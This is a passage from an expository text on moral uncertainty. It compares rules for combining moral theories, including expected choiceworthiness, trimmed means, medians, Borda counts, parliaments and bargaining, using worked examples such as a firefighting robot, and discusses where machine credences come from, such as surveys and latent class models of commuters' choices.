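A simpler rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence, but its results depend on how finely one divides the theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours the killing, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. The theory that forbids the killing now has the highest credence, so the rule tells her not to kill, although her view of the case has not changed.

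Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule of following one's most probable theory, propose treating two theories as one only if they will never require different actions. This can split a theory into many versions, each with a small credence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If she is unsure how much extra weight to give, she might divide the 0.98 equally among 98 versions, leaving each with 0.01. Utilitarianism is then her most probable theory, and under the rule she has to follow it even where it conflicts with all 98 versions.

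Choosing the action most likely to be right avoids this problem but ignores how much is at stake. In another of the book's cases, a doctor named Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole dose would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100. Sharing it would bring each of them to 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

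| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shared | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Sharing the drug is certainly not the best action, because under each theory another action scores higher. But sharing scores only 1 or 2 points below the best action, while each alternative has an even chance of scoring 50 points below it. Any rule that always picks an action ranked highest under some theory must reject sharing.

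The direct argument for expected choiceworthiness is an analogy with expected utility, the standard way to deal with uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues point out that people use expected utility whatever they are uncertain about, even necessary truths. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7, although the digit could not have been different. If moral truths are also necessary, that is no reason to use a different rule for uncertainty about them.

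They also describe a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat the chicken, which seems absurd.

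The analogy between empirical and moral uncertainty supports treating the two alike, but it does not show that maximizing expected utility is right for either. Some decision theorists prefer a formula that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and MacAskill and colleagues would accept the same change for moral uncertainty.

### What a common scale requires

Under factual uncertainty, one set of utilities usually measures every outcome, but under moral uncertainty each theory has its own scores. Adding these scores makes sense only if the size of the differences between one theory's scores is meaningful and a one-point difference means the same under every theory.

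Temperature scales meet the first condition. Their zero is arbitrary, but the gap between 10 and 30 degrees is twice the gap between 10 and 20. How a moral theory ranks gambles can determine the size of such gaps. If saving one person for certain is as good, under the theory, as a 50 per cent chance of saving two, then the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to two.

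Some moral theories only rank actions. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. It treats murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. A designer could score the three acts 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 100 and 101. Both sets of scores fit the ranking, but they can lead to different choices when added to another theory's scores.

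Absolute prohibitions are also hard to represent on a scale of this kind. The scale can place a lie between murder and the truth only if some probability of committing murder is exactly as bad as lying for certain. A theory that forbids murder absolutely may count any probability of murder above zero as worse than the lie. No finite score for murder can express this. A score of minus infinity fails when every available action has some small chance of breaking the prohibition, because every action then totals minus infinity and the rule cannot choose between them.

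Theories can also meet the first condition and fail the second. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of the years lived. Suppose a drug would give each of two 16-year-olds nine more years. Saving the second as well as the first adds 25 − 16 = 9 utilitarian points and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian point, so one could treat a prioritarian point as worth nine utilitarian ones. If the patients are 64, however, the prioritarian gain is only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the exchange rate becomes about 16.5 to 1. (The book rounds the gain to 0.5 and gets 18.) Under both theories, saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, but this is not enough to establish a common unit.

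### How a 1 per cent theory can decide

The rule can give troubling results even when the scores share a scale. Szabo and colleagues imagine a small firefighting robot that reaches a smoke-filled hallway about five minutes before the human crew. The open door on the right leads to a burning room where a person lies collapsed. The room will burn out before the crew arrives unless the robot controls the flames. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot has time for only one room.

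The utilitarian theory scores each action by the expected number of people it abandons. Going left abandons one person and scores −1, while going right abandons an expected two and scores −2. The deontological theory includes a duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger. Under this theory, going left scores −10,000 because it means leaving the collapsed person to die, and going right scores −1,000 because people may be trapped on the left. Most of the robot's stakeholders are utilitarians, so its credence is 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology.

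Left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

Right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right, even though it has 99 per cent credence in a theory that opposes doing so. It would go right with any credence in deontology above 1 in 9,001, or about 0.011 per cent.

This is an example of fanaticism, which Szabo and colleagues define formally. They call a group of theories dominant if the rule ranks the actions the same way using that group alone as it does using all the theories, but ranks them differently using only the remaining theories. Deontology is dominant in the robot's case. For a number *k* between 0 and 0.5, a rule is *k*-fanatical if, for every starting set of theories and actions, it is possible to add new theories that have a total credence of at most *k* and are dominant. They call a rule Pascalian if it is *k*-fanatical for every such *k*, however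 small. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

The definition covers every starting set because a theory with little credence can sometimes justifiably decide a case. For example, if two theories with equal credence favour opposite actions equally strongly, a third can reasonably break the tie.

Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian by constructing a new theory whose scores are large enough to offset its low credence. If the robot started with utilitarianism alone, a theory with a credence of one in a million could send it to the right-hand room by scoring that room 3 million points above the left-hand one. Multiplied by the credence, that lead is worth 3 points, which outweighs the utilitarian difference of 1.

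Maximin, which picks the action whose lowest score under any theory is highest, is Pascalian too. It ignores credences and sends the robot to the right room, because the lowest score there is −1,000, compared with −10,000 for the left room. The two rules can disagree because maximin uses only each action's lowest score, while expected choiceworthiness uses all the scores, weighted by credence. Suppose the deontological theory scored the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000. The right room would still have the higher expected choiceworthiness, 18.02 to 9.01, but the lowest scores would now be the utilitarian ones, −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so maximin would send the robot to the left room.

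The strength of the example depends on where its large numbers come from. Szabo and colleagues use them to represent the force of a duty. With deontological scores of −10 and −1, which keep the same ranking and the same ratio, the left room would score better, at −1.09 against −1.99. A critic could say that the designer caused the fanaticism by choosing a scale. Szabo and colleagues reply that some moral views do imply enormous stakes. International law prohibits torture even to prevent a catastrophe, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, can lead a utilitarian to extreme scores as well.

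### Trimmed means and medians

A few extreme values can distort an average, and Szabo and colleagues adapt two of the standard statistical remedies. The *k*-trimmed mean sorts the theories by their scores for an action. It removes theories from the bottom as long as their total credence is at most *k*, does the same at the top, and adds up the remaining scores weighted by credence. With *k* set to 0.1, the robot's deontological scores are removed, the totals are −0.99 and −1.98, and the robot goes left.

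They prove that this rule is not fanatical for credences up to *k* but is fanatical for larger ones. If *k* is 0.1, for example, deontology has no influence at a credence of 0.10. At 0.11 it is no longer trimmed, the totals become −1,100.89 and −111.78, and deontology makes the robot go right.

Another defect of the rule as defined is that it can remove different theories for different actions. Suppose *k* is 0.3 and three theories score two actions as follows.

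| Credence | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 98 |

Every theory ranks A above B. For A, the rule discards the score of 200, which leaves a total of 39.5. For B, the highest score belongs to a theory with a credence of 0.35, which is too much to discard, so all three scores count and the total is 58.3. The rule therefore chooses B, which violates the weak Pareto principle. Dividing A's total by the remaining credence of 0.8 raises it only to 49.4, still below B's total. One remedy is to remove exactly 0.3 of the credence from each end, splitting a theory's credence where necessary. A then wins by 66.25 to 64.75.

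The weighted median is the limiting case of trimming. An action's median is the score at which theories that score the action higher have a total credence of at most 0.5, and theories that score it lower also have a total credence of at most 0.5. If two scores qualify, the rule averages them. The median is −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not *k*-fanatical for any *k* below 0.5.

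The median achieves this by ignoring stakes. With only two theories, it always comes from the one with more credence. The robot would still go left with credences of 0.51 in utilitarianism and 0.49 in deontology, although the deontological loss is 9,000 times the utilitarian gain. If the credences were exactly equal, the rule would average the scores, giving −5,000.5 for the left room and −501 for the right, and the robot would go right because of the large deontological loss. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this insensitivity to stakes may be a serious drawback. They suggest that a trimmed mean with a moderate *k* may be the best compromise, but leave the choice of *k* to future work.

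The proof that the median is not fanatical also covers only a starting set with one theory. This is enough because a rule counts as non-fanatical if there is at least one starting set of theories that no added low-credence theory can dominate. In other cases, a theory with very little credence can still determine the choice.

| Credence | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 8 |
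| 0.02 | 3 | 7 |

Adding the third theory changes the median from 5 to 3 for A and from 4.5 to 7 for B, because its scores lie between those of the other two theories for both actions. A theory with 2 per cent credence therefore reverses the choice from A to B without any extreme scores. Expected choiceworthiness would still favour A, by 4.96 to 4.55.

### Giving each theory an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues choose a method based on the kind of information the theories provide. For theories that only rank actions, they recommend the Borda count, with each theory's points multiplied by the credence in that theory. They give the example of a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

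| Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

If the judge follows the most likely moral theory, or chooses the action most likely to be right, she will convict. The Borda count instead favors a retrial, which scores 1.34, compared with 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

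A retrial would also beat each alternative in a head-to-head vote, and many voting theorists prefer rules that always elect such a winner when there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules for moral uncertainty because credences change, and gaining credence in a theory should never make the result worse by that theory's ranking. In their example, a military commander has credence in five moral theories and chooses among four plans, using a rule that picks the plan whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. It picks plan D. She then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks the plans C, D, B, A, and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 5/20. The rule now picks B, which that theory ranks below D. No rule that always elects a head-to-head winner can avoid this kind of result. The Borda count avoids it, but unchosen options can affect its result, as they can in votes among people.

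For example, suppose both of the robot's theories only rank actions, with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The left room wins a Borda count by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose a programmer lists two ways of fighting the fire on the right, with water or with foam, and both theories prefer water. The left room scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right room with water scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so the robot goes right because the programmer split one option into two.

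The Borda count also discards useful information when the gaps between each theory's scores are meaningful but the theories share no common unit. For such theories, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling the scores in each decision so that all theories give the same score to their best action and the same score to their worst. Another method, variance normalisation, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how the methods differ when two theories have a credence of 0.5 each.

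| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Total of raw scores | Borda count | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.11 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 1 | 9 | 2.00 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 1.11 |

The raw scores favour C only because the second theory's numbers are larger. The Borda count produces a three-way tie, although B is nearly the best action under both theories. Equalising either the range or the variance of the theories' scores makes B the top choice.

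Lockhart defended his method as fair competition between theories, but Andrew Sepielli objected that equalising the extremes is arbitrary because other features could be equalised instead. MacAskill and colleagues accept the aim of an "equal say" but argue that only equal variance achieves it. The range depends only on the highest-scored and lowest-scored actions. A theory that scores half the actions at 0 and half at 10 would have a large effect on most comparisons, while one that scores nearly all of them at 5 would have hardly any.

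They recommend giving theories equal influence only where the theories are incomparable. A theory cannot be treated unfairly, and if a common scale shows that little is at stake under one theory, its scores should remain small. Whether to normalise in the robot's case therefore depends on what the −10,000 means. Normalisation corrects an error if the figure is an arbitrary number on deontology's own scale, but it discards information if the stakes really are thousands of times greater for deontology than for utilitarianism.

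Takeshita and colleagues implement Bogosian's procedure for combining different kinds of theory, which uses Borda points for rankings and standard deviations for rescaling. The result depends heavily on which actions are used to calculate the standard deviation. They use only the actions available in the decision, because it is hard to select a representative set. With two actions, this makes every theory's gap exactly 2 units, so stakes have no effect and only credence counts. Bogosian had proposed a broad, representative set, so that a decision could count as important or unimportant for a theory. Suppose that over such a set the robot's utilitarian scores had a standard deviation of 1 and its deontological scores had one of 50. Deontology's gap of 9,000 would shrink to 180, or 1.8 after multiplying by its credence of 0.01. Utilitarianism's weighted gap would be 0.99, so the robot would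 go right again.

The table gives the results of all these rules for the robot, with the variance calculated over the two rooms only.

| Rule | Left room | Right room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | −100.99 | −11.98 | Right |
| Maximin | −10,000 | −1,000 | Right |
| Likeliest theory | −1 | −2 | Left |
| Borda count | 0.99 | 0.01 | Left |
| Equal variance | −2.00 | −3.96 | Left |
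| Trimmed mean (*k* = 0.1) | −0.99 | −1.98 | Left |
| Weighted median | −1 | −2 | Left |

The example shows the danger of fanaticism, but a designer cannot use it to choose among the five rules that avoid fanaticism here. With two theories and two actions, four of the rules choose the action preferred by the theory with more credence, and the trimmed mean does the same whenever the other theory's credence is at most *k*.

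### Parliaments and bargains

The rules described so far treat each decision separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Delegates can give way on matters that are minor under their theory in return for support on those that are serious.

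Suppose a parliament has 60 utilitarian and 40 deontological delegates, who disagree on two issues. Each group scores the results on its own theory's scale. The first issue is worth 1 point to the utilitarians and 10 to the deontologists, and the second is worth 10 to the utilitarians and 1 to the deontologists.

| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians win both votes | 11 | 0 |
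| Lottery on each issue, weighted by votes | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Each side wins the issue it values more | 10 | 10 |

Under ordinary majority voting, the utilitarians can win both issues and have no reason to trade. Bostrom proposed that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle each vote, with each option's chance proportional to its votes. The utilitarians then expect only 6.6 without a deal, so they gain by trading. In Bostrom's version, the parliament still chooses the option with the most votes. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in 2021 and also favoured a voting rule with proportional chances. They showed that other approaches to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different procedures.

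A parliament doesn't need a common scale, and a small faction gains nothing by inflating its scores. But a programmer must still decide, among other things, which future decisions the delegates can trade over, who sets the agenda, and how delegates reach a deal when several are possible. The robot in the hallway faces a single urgent decision, so the one deontological delegate in a hundred has nothing to offer the other 99 unless the parliament also covers later emergencies.

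Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different interests reach agreements. One standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, can include credences as bargaining weights. It selects the option *a* that maximises

Πₜ (t(a) − dₜ)^c(t)

Here *dₜ* is theory *t*'s disagreement point, the score it would get if negotiations failed. The formula multiplies the theories' gains over their disagreement points, each raised to the power of the theory's credence. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies the product for every option by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. In the example with two issues, if both disagreement points are 0, the trade has a product of 10. Giving either side both issues has a product of 0, because the other side gains nothing.

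The formula is more precise than a parliament, but the result depends on the disagreement points, which the moral theories do not supply. If failed negotiations led to a majority vote, the utilitarians' disagreement point would be 11. The trade would then leave them worse off, and no bargain would be possible. For the robot, a natural disagreement point is each theory's score for the room it ranks lower. The product is then 0 for both rooms, because each room leaves one theory with no gain. Whether the robot should choose at random is itself a moral question, but if it does, the product is highest when it goes left with a probability of 0.99, the same as its credence in utilitarianism.

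### Objections to the whole approach

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral uncertainty affects what anyone ought to do. They hold that this depends on the true moral theory, and that people who act sensibly on false moral beliefs still do wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter but might. The risotto is at least as good on either view and better on one, so it seems clear that she should choose it. They conclude that "ought" has a second sense, about what a conscientious person would do given her moral uncertainty. In this sense Susan ought to share the drug, although she knows that sharing is not the best action on any view she finds plausible.

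Weatherson also objects that this kind of reasoning is a fetish, because good people care about others' welfare or keeping promises, not about rightness as such. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can also care about rightness, and that Weatherson himself allows someone to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might take advantage of others. Someone unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty still has to decide how to act on that uncertainty, even without thinking about rightness in the abstract.

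Another objection is that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is too demanding. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. If failing to give is gravely wrong on his view, and little is lost by giving on other views, a small credence in his view might be enough to require giving. MacAskill and colleagues respond that this depends on the stakes. When they wrote, saving a child's life through an effective charity cost about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to pay that sum for a one in ten chance of saving a drowning child, which suggests that the stakes are at least ten times higher if Singer is right than if he is wrong. A credence of about 0.1 would then be enough to require giving. The intuition is less firm for a one in a hundred chance, so someone with a credence below 0.01 might be entitled to keep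 the money. MacAskill and colleagues regard the need for such estimates as a sign that the rule does not automatically produce drastic conclusions.

The most important objection for a designer concerns the choice of rule. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can also be unsure whether to use expected choiceworthiness or the median, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. In the robot's case, the two rules give opposite answers. If the designer has a credence of 0.5 in each and averages their totals, the right room wins by −6.99 to −51.00. This is because expected choiceworthiness produces much larger numbers, so combining rules raises the same common-scale problem as combining moral theories. If each rule gets one vote instead, the result is a tie.

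MacAskill and colleagues reply that the regress is not infinite in practice. Even if someone could be uncertain at any given level, it does not follow that they could be uncertain at every level at once, and people soon reach questions they have never considered. They sketch a procedure in which people move up the levels until they reach one where they have no doubt, then follow the theory they hold there. They admit that this procedure is flawed because it would stop people from acting on any rule they doubted even slightly. They also note that the problem extends beyond ethics, because anyone who believes in rational choice can be unsure which theory of it is correct.

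## Where the probabilities come from, and how context changes them

Most rules for combining moral theories need a credence for each theory. This can be one person's confidence that the theory is right, the share of a population that holds it, or a number that a designer chooses. Expected choiceworthiness can be calculated with any of the three, but they mean different things and change for different reasons.

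### Three meanings of credence

Zanetti (2023), in *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty*, describes someone who prefers option A to option B but is unsure which of two moral views is right. One view permits both options and the other permits only B. A credence of 0.6 in the stricter view would measure her own confidence in it. A good argument for that view should raise her credence, even if nobody else hears the argument.

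If 60 per cent of a town's residents hold the stricter view, that figure describes the town, and it can change when residents change their minds or move away. A designer who enters 0.6 into a program may be reporting a belief or a survey result, or may have chosen the value because the machine behaves acceptably with it.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, explicitly replace the first meaning with the second. They define credence as the share of the population that adheres to a theory, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen member adheres to it. They call this congruent with the older definition, the probability that the theory is correct. Both numbers behave like probabilities, but the share of adherents does not measure how likely the theory is to be correct.

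A theory that 60 per cent of people favour could have almost any probability of being right. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people favour theory A and 400 favour theory B, that exactly one theory is correct, and that there is no other evidence. If the people judge independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of picking the correct theory, the vote makes A about 3,000 times as likely as B, but if each has only a 49 per cent chance, the same vote favours B by the same factor. If they all copied their opinions from a few teachers, the vote shows little more than what those teachers thought.

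A tally of answers can also hide how unsure each person was. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) distinguishes disagreement between people from one person's indecision, and includes a coin flip among the possible answers. Without that option, a 60–40 split could come from two firmly opposed camps or from people who all found the case nearly balanced.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) uses "moral uncertainty" in another sense. It measures the entropy of a language model's probabilities over the choices in a Moral Machine dilemma, which is higher the more evenly they are spread. Randomly switching off parts of the model as it answered raised the entropy and brought its choices closer to people's. This entropy measures the model's uncertainty between two actions, so it cannot serve as a credence in a moral theory.

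### Which arguments survive

The main argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness is that moral uncertainty resembles uncertainty about facts. This argument applies only when the credences express someone's confidence. If they are instead the shares of a population that hold each moral view, the expected choiceworthiness is a weighted vote and needs a defence based on fairness.

Susan can divide a drug between a human and a chimpanzee, and the argument for sharing it still partly holds when the probabilities represent shares of a population. If half the population thinks that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and half thinks that it counts for nothing, each side loses very little by its own standard when the drug is shared. That is a reason to compromise, but it requires a common scale for comparing moral views across people and the assumption that strong views deserve more influence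 than weak ones.

Two other arguments apply more easily to a population. A group of voters should not lose influence because it is divided into two factions, just as utilitarianism should not lose influence because it is divided into two versions. Jane chooses the risotto because it is at least as good as the foie gras on every view she considers. This reasoning also works for a population, because nobody has a moral objection to the risotto.

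Takeshita and colleagues report Bogosian's two reasons for building morally uncertain machines. The first is cooperation, which concerns what share of people hold each view, and the second is following the right theory, which requires considering how likely each theory is to be correct. Credences based on a survey of philosophers help with the second only if philosophers' opinions are good evidence of moral truth.

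The source of the probabilities also affects how to treat fanaticism. A person may reasonably ignore a theory in which she has 1 per cent confidence, but a town that ignores 1 per cent of its residents is excluding real people. However, if each theory's supporters provide its scores, a small group could control decisions by exaggerating them.

None of these arguments supports a setting chosen by a designer until the designer says what it represents. The designer can defend the setting by its results, but only by judging those results against some other moral standard.

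### Finding moral classes in people's choices

Martinho and colleagues estimate population shares with a latent class choice model. The model assumes that a population contains a few classes, that members of a class weigh consequences in the same way, and that nobody knows beforehand who belongs to which class. The probability that a randomly chosen person picks action *a* is

P(a) = Σₜ P(t) × Pₜ(a)

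where P(t) is the share of people in class *t*, and Pₜ(a) is the probability that a member of that class picks *a*. A program searches for the shares and weights that make the observed choices most likely. The shares then serve as credences, and each class's utility for an action serves as its choiceworthiness.

The data came from a 2017 experiment with 99 people, roughly representative of regular car commuters in the Netherlands. Each person supported or opposed each of 16 transport schemes, giving 1,584 choices. Each scheme would raise or lower each of four things: the yearly tax on owning a car by €300, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year, and deaths by five a year.

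The first three rows below show the share and weights of each of the three classes that Martinho and colleagues found. A higher weight means stronger opposition to an increase, and an asterisk marks weights that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The fourth row averages the classes' weights in proportion to their shares, and the last row comes from a model that treats everyone as one class.

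| | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Financially-driven" | 14% | 2.56 | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.56* |
| "Want-it-all's" | 65% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| "Efficient" | 22% | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36* |
| Average of the classes | | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| One-class model | | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.79 |

The credences depend on the number of classes, which was partly a matter of judgement. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit to the data against its complexity, supported four or more classes. Martinho and colleagues chose three because more would have been hard to interpret and the fourth improved the fit by less than 4 per cent.

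The supplement to *Computer Says I Don't Know* gives each class's utility for every scheme, so readers can follow a single decision. One scheme lowers tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths, while another does the reverse.

| | Share | Cheaper and faster | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 14% | 1.39 | −2.43 |
| Want-it-all's | 65% | −0.52 | 3.56 |
| Efficient | 22% | 2.88 | −0.40 |
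| Weighted total | | 0.48 | 1.88 |

The safer scheme wins, although two of the three classes prefer the cheaper and faster one. The cheaper and faster scheme would win if the largest class made up less than about 46 per cent of the population and the ratio between the other two classes stayed the same.

Martinho and colleagues then compared a "morally uncertain" AI, which uses the three classes, with a "morally certain" one, which uses the one-class model. The two AIs ranked the 16 schemes identically. In 5,000 random pairs of schemes with intermediate values, they chose differently in 85 (1.7 per cent), and the differences in utility there were small.

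There are few disagreements because the uncertain AI behaves exactly as if it had the single set of weights in the fourth row of the first table, which is nearly proportional to the last row. Each class's utility is a weighted sum of the same four effects, so averaging the classes' utilities produces another weighted sum. Maximising the weighted total therefore averages the classes, although Martinho and colleagues present their method as an alternative to averaging everyone's preferences into one profile. The classes would make more difference under a rule such as the Borda count or the median, which cannot be reduced to one set of weights.

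The shares are also imprecise. The largest class is estimated to be 4.7 times the size of the smallest, but the reported standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 2.4 to 9. It is also unclear whether the classes represent moral views. Martinho and colleagues treat each set of weights as a moral theory because the trade-offs affect people's well-being, but they do not link the classes to established theories. A commuter who wants a lower tax on her own car may be expressing self-interest. If so, the 14 per cent is the share of people with that priority, and it is hard to see why a machine should treat it as the probability of a moral view.

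They recommend the uncertain AI over the certain one, partly because a model with three classes fits the commuters' choices better than a model with one. The better fit makes it a more accurate description of the commuters, but does not show that their preferences should decide the policy.

### Using a group to learn about one person

A latent class model sorts people into a few types. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each person their own weights but assumes that people in the same group have similar weights. The group's answers then help to estimate the weights of someone who has answered only a few questions.

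Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, developed such a model to explain how children learn whose welfare matters and how much. They represent a moral theory as a set of weights on six relationships: self, kin, membership of the same group, common humanity, direct reciprocity (as between friends) and indirect reciprocity (as between members of a cooperative community). How much one person values another is the sum of the weights for the relationships that connect them, plus a term for personal feelings. Leaving feelings aside, if someone's weights are 0.3 for kin, 0.2 for the group and 0.1 for all people, a sister in the same group counts for 0.6 and a stranger outside it for 0.1.

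The learner has to work backwards from people's actions to these weights. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the average of that person's group:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is person *i*'s set of weights, w_g is the group's average or norm, and Σ_g describes how much members differ. The learner infers the norm and the individual weights at the same time.

A simplified version with a single weight shows how the group affects the estimate. Let *k* be the influence of a person's own answers:

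estimate = k × own answers + (1 − k) × group average

k = variance within the group / (variance within the group + error variance of the person's own answers)

Suppose the group's average weight for sparing a child is 1, with a variance of 0.25 among members. One woman's few answers suggest a weight of 2, with an error variance of 0.75. Then *k* is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.25, close to the group's average. If she gives nine times as many answers and they still suggest 2, the error variance falls to about 0.083, *k* rises to 0.75 and the estimate is 1.75. Her original answers would also give 1.75 if the group's variance were 2.25, because the average of a very diverse group is a poor guide to any one member.

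Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner mostly saw decisions by its own relatives and group. It quickly inferred their weights, but its estimates of the other group's weights remained very uncertain. A designer whose data come mainly from one community would face the same problem.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied the approach to real answers from the Moral Machine. They first replaced the website's characters and traffic details with 18 more abstract features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor". The model also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who strongly favour infants also tend to favour pregnant women, evidence about one weight helps estimate the other.

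Kim and colleagues drew samples of between 4 and 128 people from the data of 10,000 visitors. They used each person's first eight judgements for training and the other five for testing. The hierarchical model's predictions improved as the sample grew. A model that learned each person's weights separately did not improve, because other people's answers could not affect its estimates. The researchers treated everyone in a sample as one group, so the test does not show how well the method works when people belong to several groups with different norms.

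They also compared the model's predictions with how long people took to answer, using 22,451 judgements by 1,727 visitors in the United States. People tended to answer more slowly when the model's probability for their choice was close to 50 per cent. This suggests that the model's probabilities reflect some of the hesitation within individuals, which a population share leaves out, though people may also take longer over a dilemma because it is more complicated.

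Pulling each person's estimate towards their group's average makes predictions better overall, but it can misrepresent someone with unusual views. If the estimate is later used to cast that person's vote, the vote will partly reflect the opinions of other group members. The normal distribution also works badly for a group with two camps. If half the members have a weight of 1 and half a weight of −1, the average is 0, which nobody holds. A latent class model would represent that group better.

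Neither the group norm nor the model's uncertainty about a person is a credence in a moral theory. A result such as "there is a 70 per cent chance that this patient values autonomy above health" concerns a fact about the patient, who could settle it by answering more questions. Kim and colleagues leave it to other methods, such as the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, to merge people's values.

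Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also argue that if everyone only adopts the values of people they care about, a society's values drift towards an average and new moral ideas never appear. In their model, people can therefore also revise their principles to fit their own attachments, so that affection for one outsider can raise the weight they give to all outsiders. A machine that takes its credences from surveys alone has no way to revise them like this.

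### Credences that vary with the action

Surveys usually ask about simplified scenarios, and a credence taken from them ignores the conditions in which a machine has to act. Szabo and Modgil propose adjusting credences on the spot, separately for each action. They discuss four reasons to do so:

- A machine with little time or computing power may calculate consequences badly, while a simple rule still works.
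- Long-term consequences may be too uncertain to support a utilitarian judgement.
- A rule may fail in a situation its authors did not foresee, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.
- A new option may turn what looked like a duty into an act beyond duty. If a car can scrape along a tunnel wall, at the risk of injuring its passenger and one pedestrian, it may no longer have to sacrifice the passenger to save pedestrians.

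Each factor is a number g(a, t), above 0 and at most 1, for action *a* and theory *t*. The product rule multiplies the initial credence by all the factors:

cₐ(t) = α × g₁(a, t) × … × gₘ(a, t) × c(t)

The minimum rule takes the smallest number among the factors and the initial credence:

cₐ(t) = α × min(g₁(a, t), …, gₘ(a, t), c(t))

In both rules, α rescales the results so that the credences for each action sum to 1.

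In Szabo and Modgil's example, the firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, so its utilitarian calculation favours saving the insulin, but the robot has too little computing power to make the prediction reliable. Szabo and Modgil give the utilitarian evaluation of the left room a reliability of 0.1 and all other evaluations a reliability of 1.

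| Left room | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reliability | 0.1 | 1 |
| Product before rescaling | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted credence, product rule | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Minimum before rescaling | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted credence, minimum rule | 0.20 | 0.80 |

For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil give the left room a utilitarian score of 1 and a deontological score of 0, and the right room scores of 0 and 3. Under the minimum rule, the right room wins by 1.2 to 0.2. It would also win without any adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, so the context affects only the margin here.

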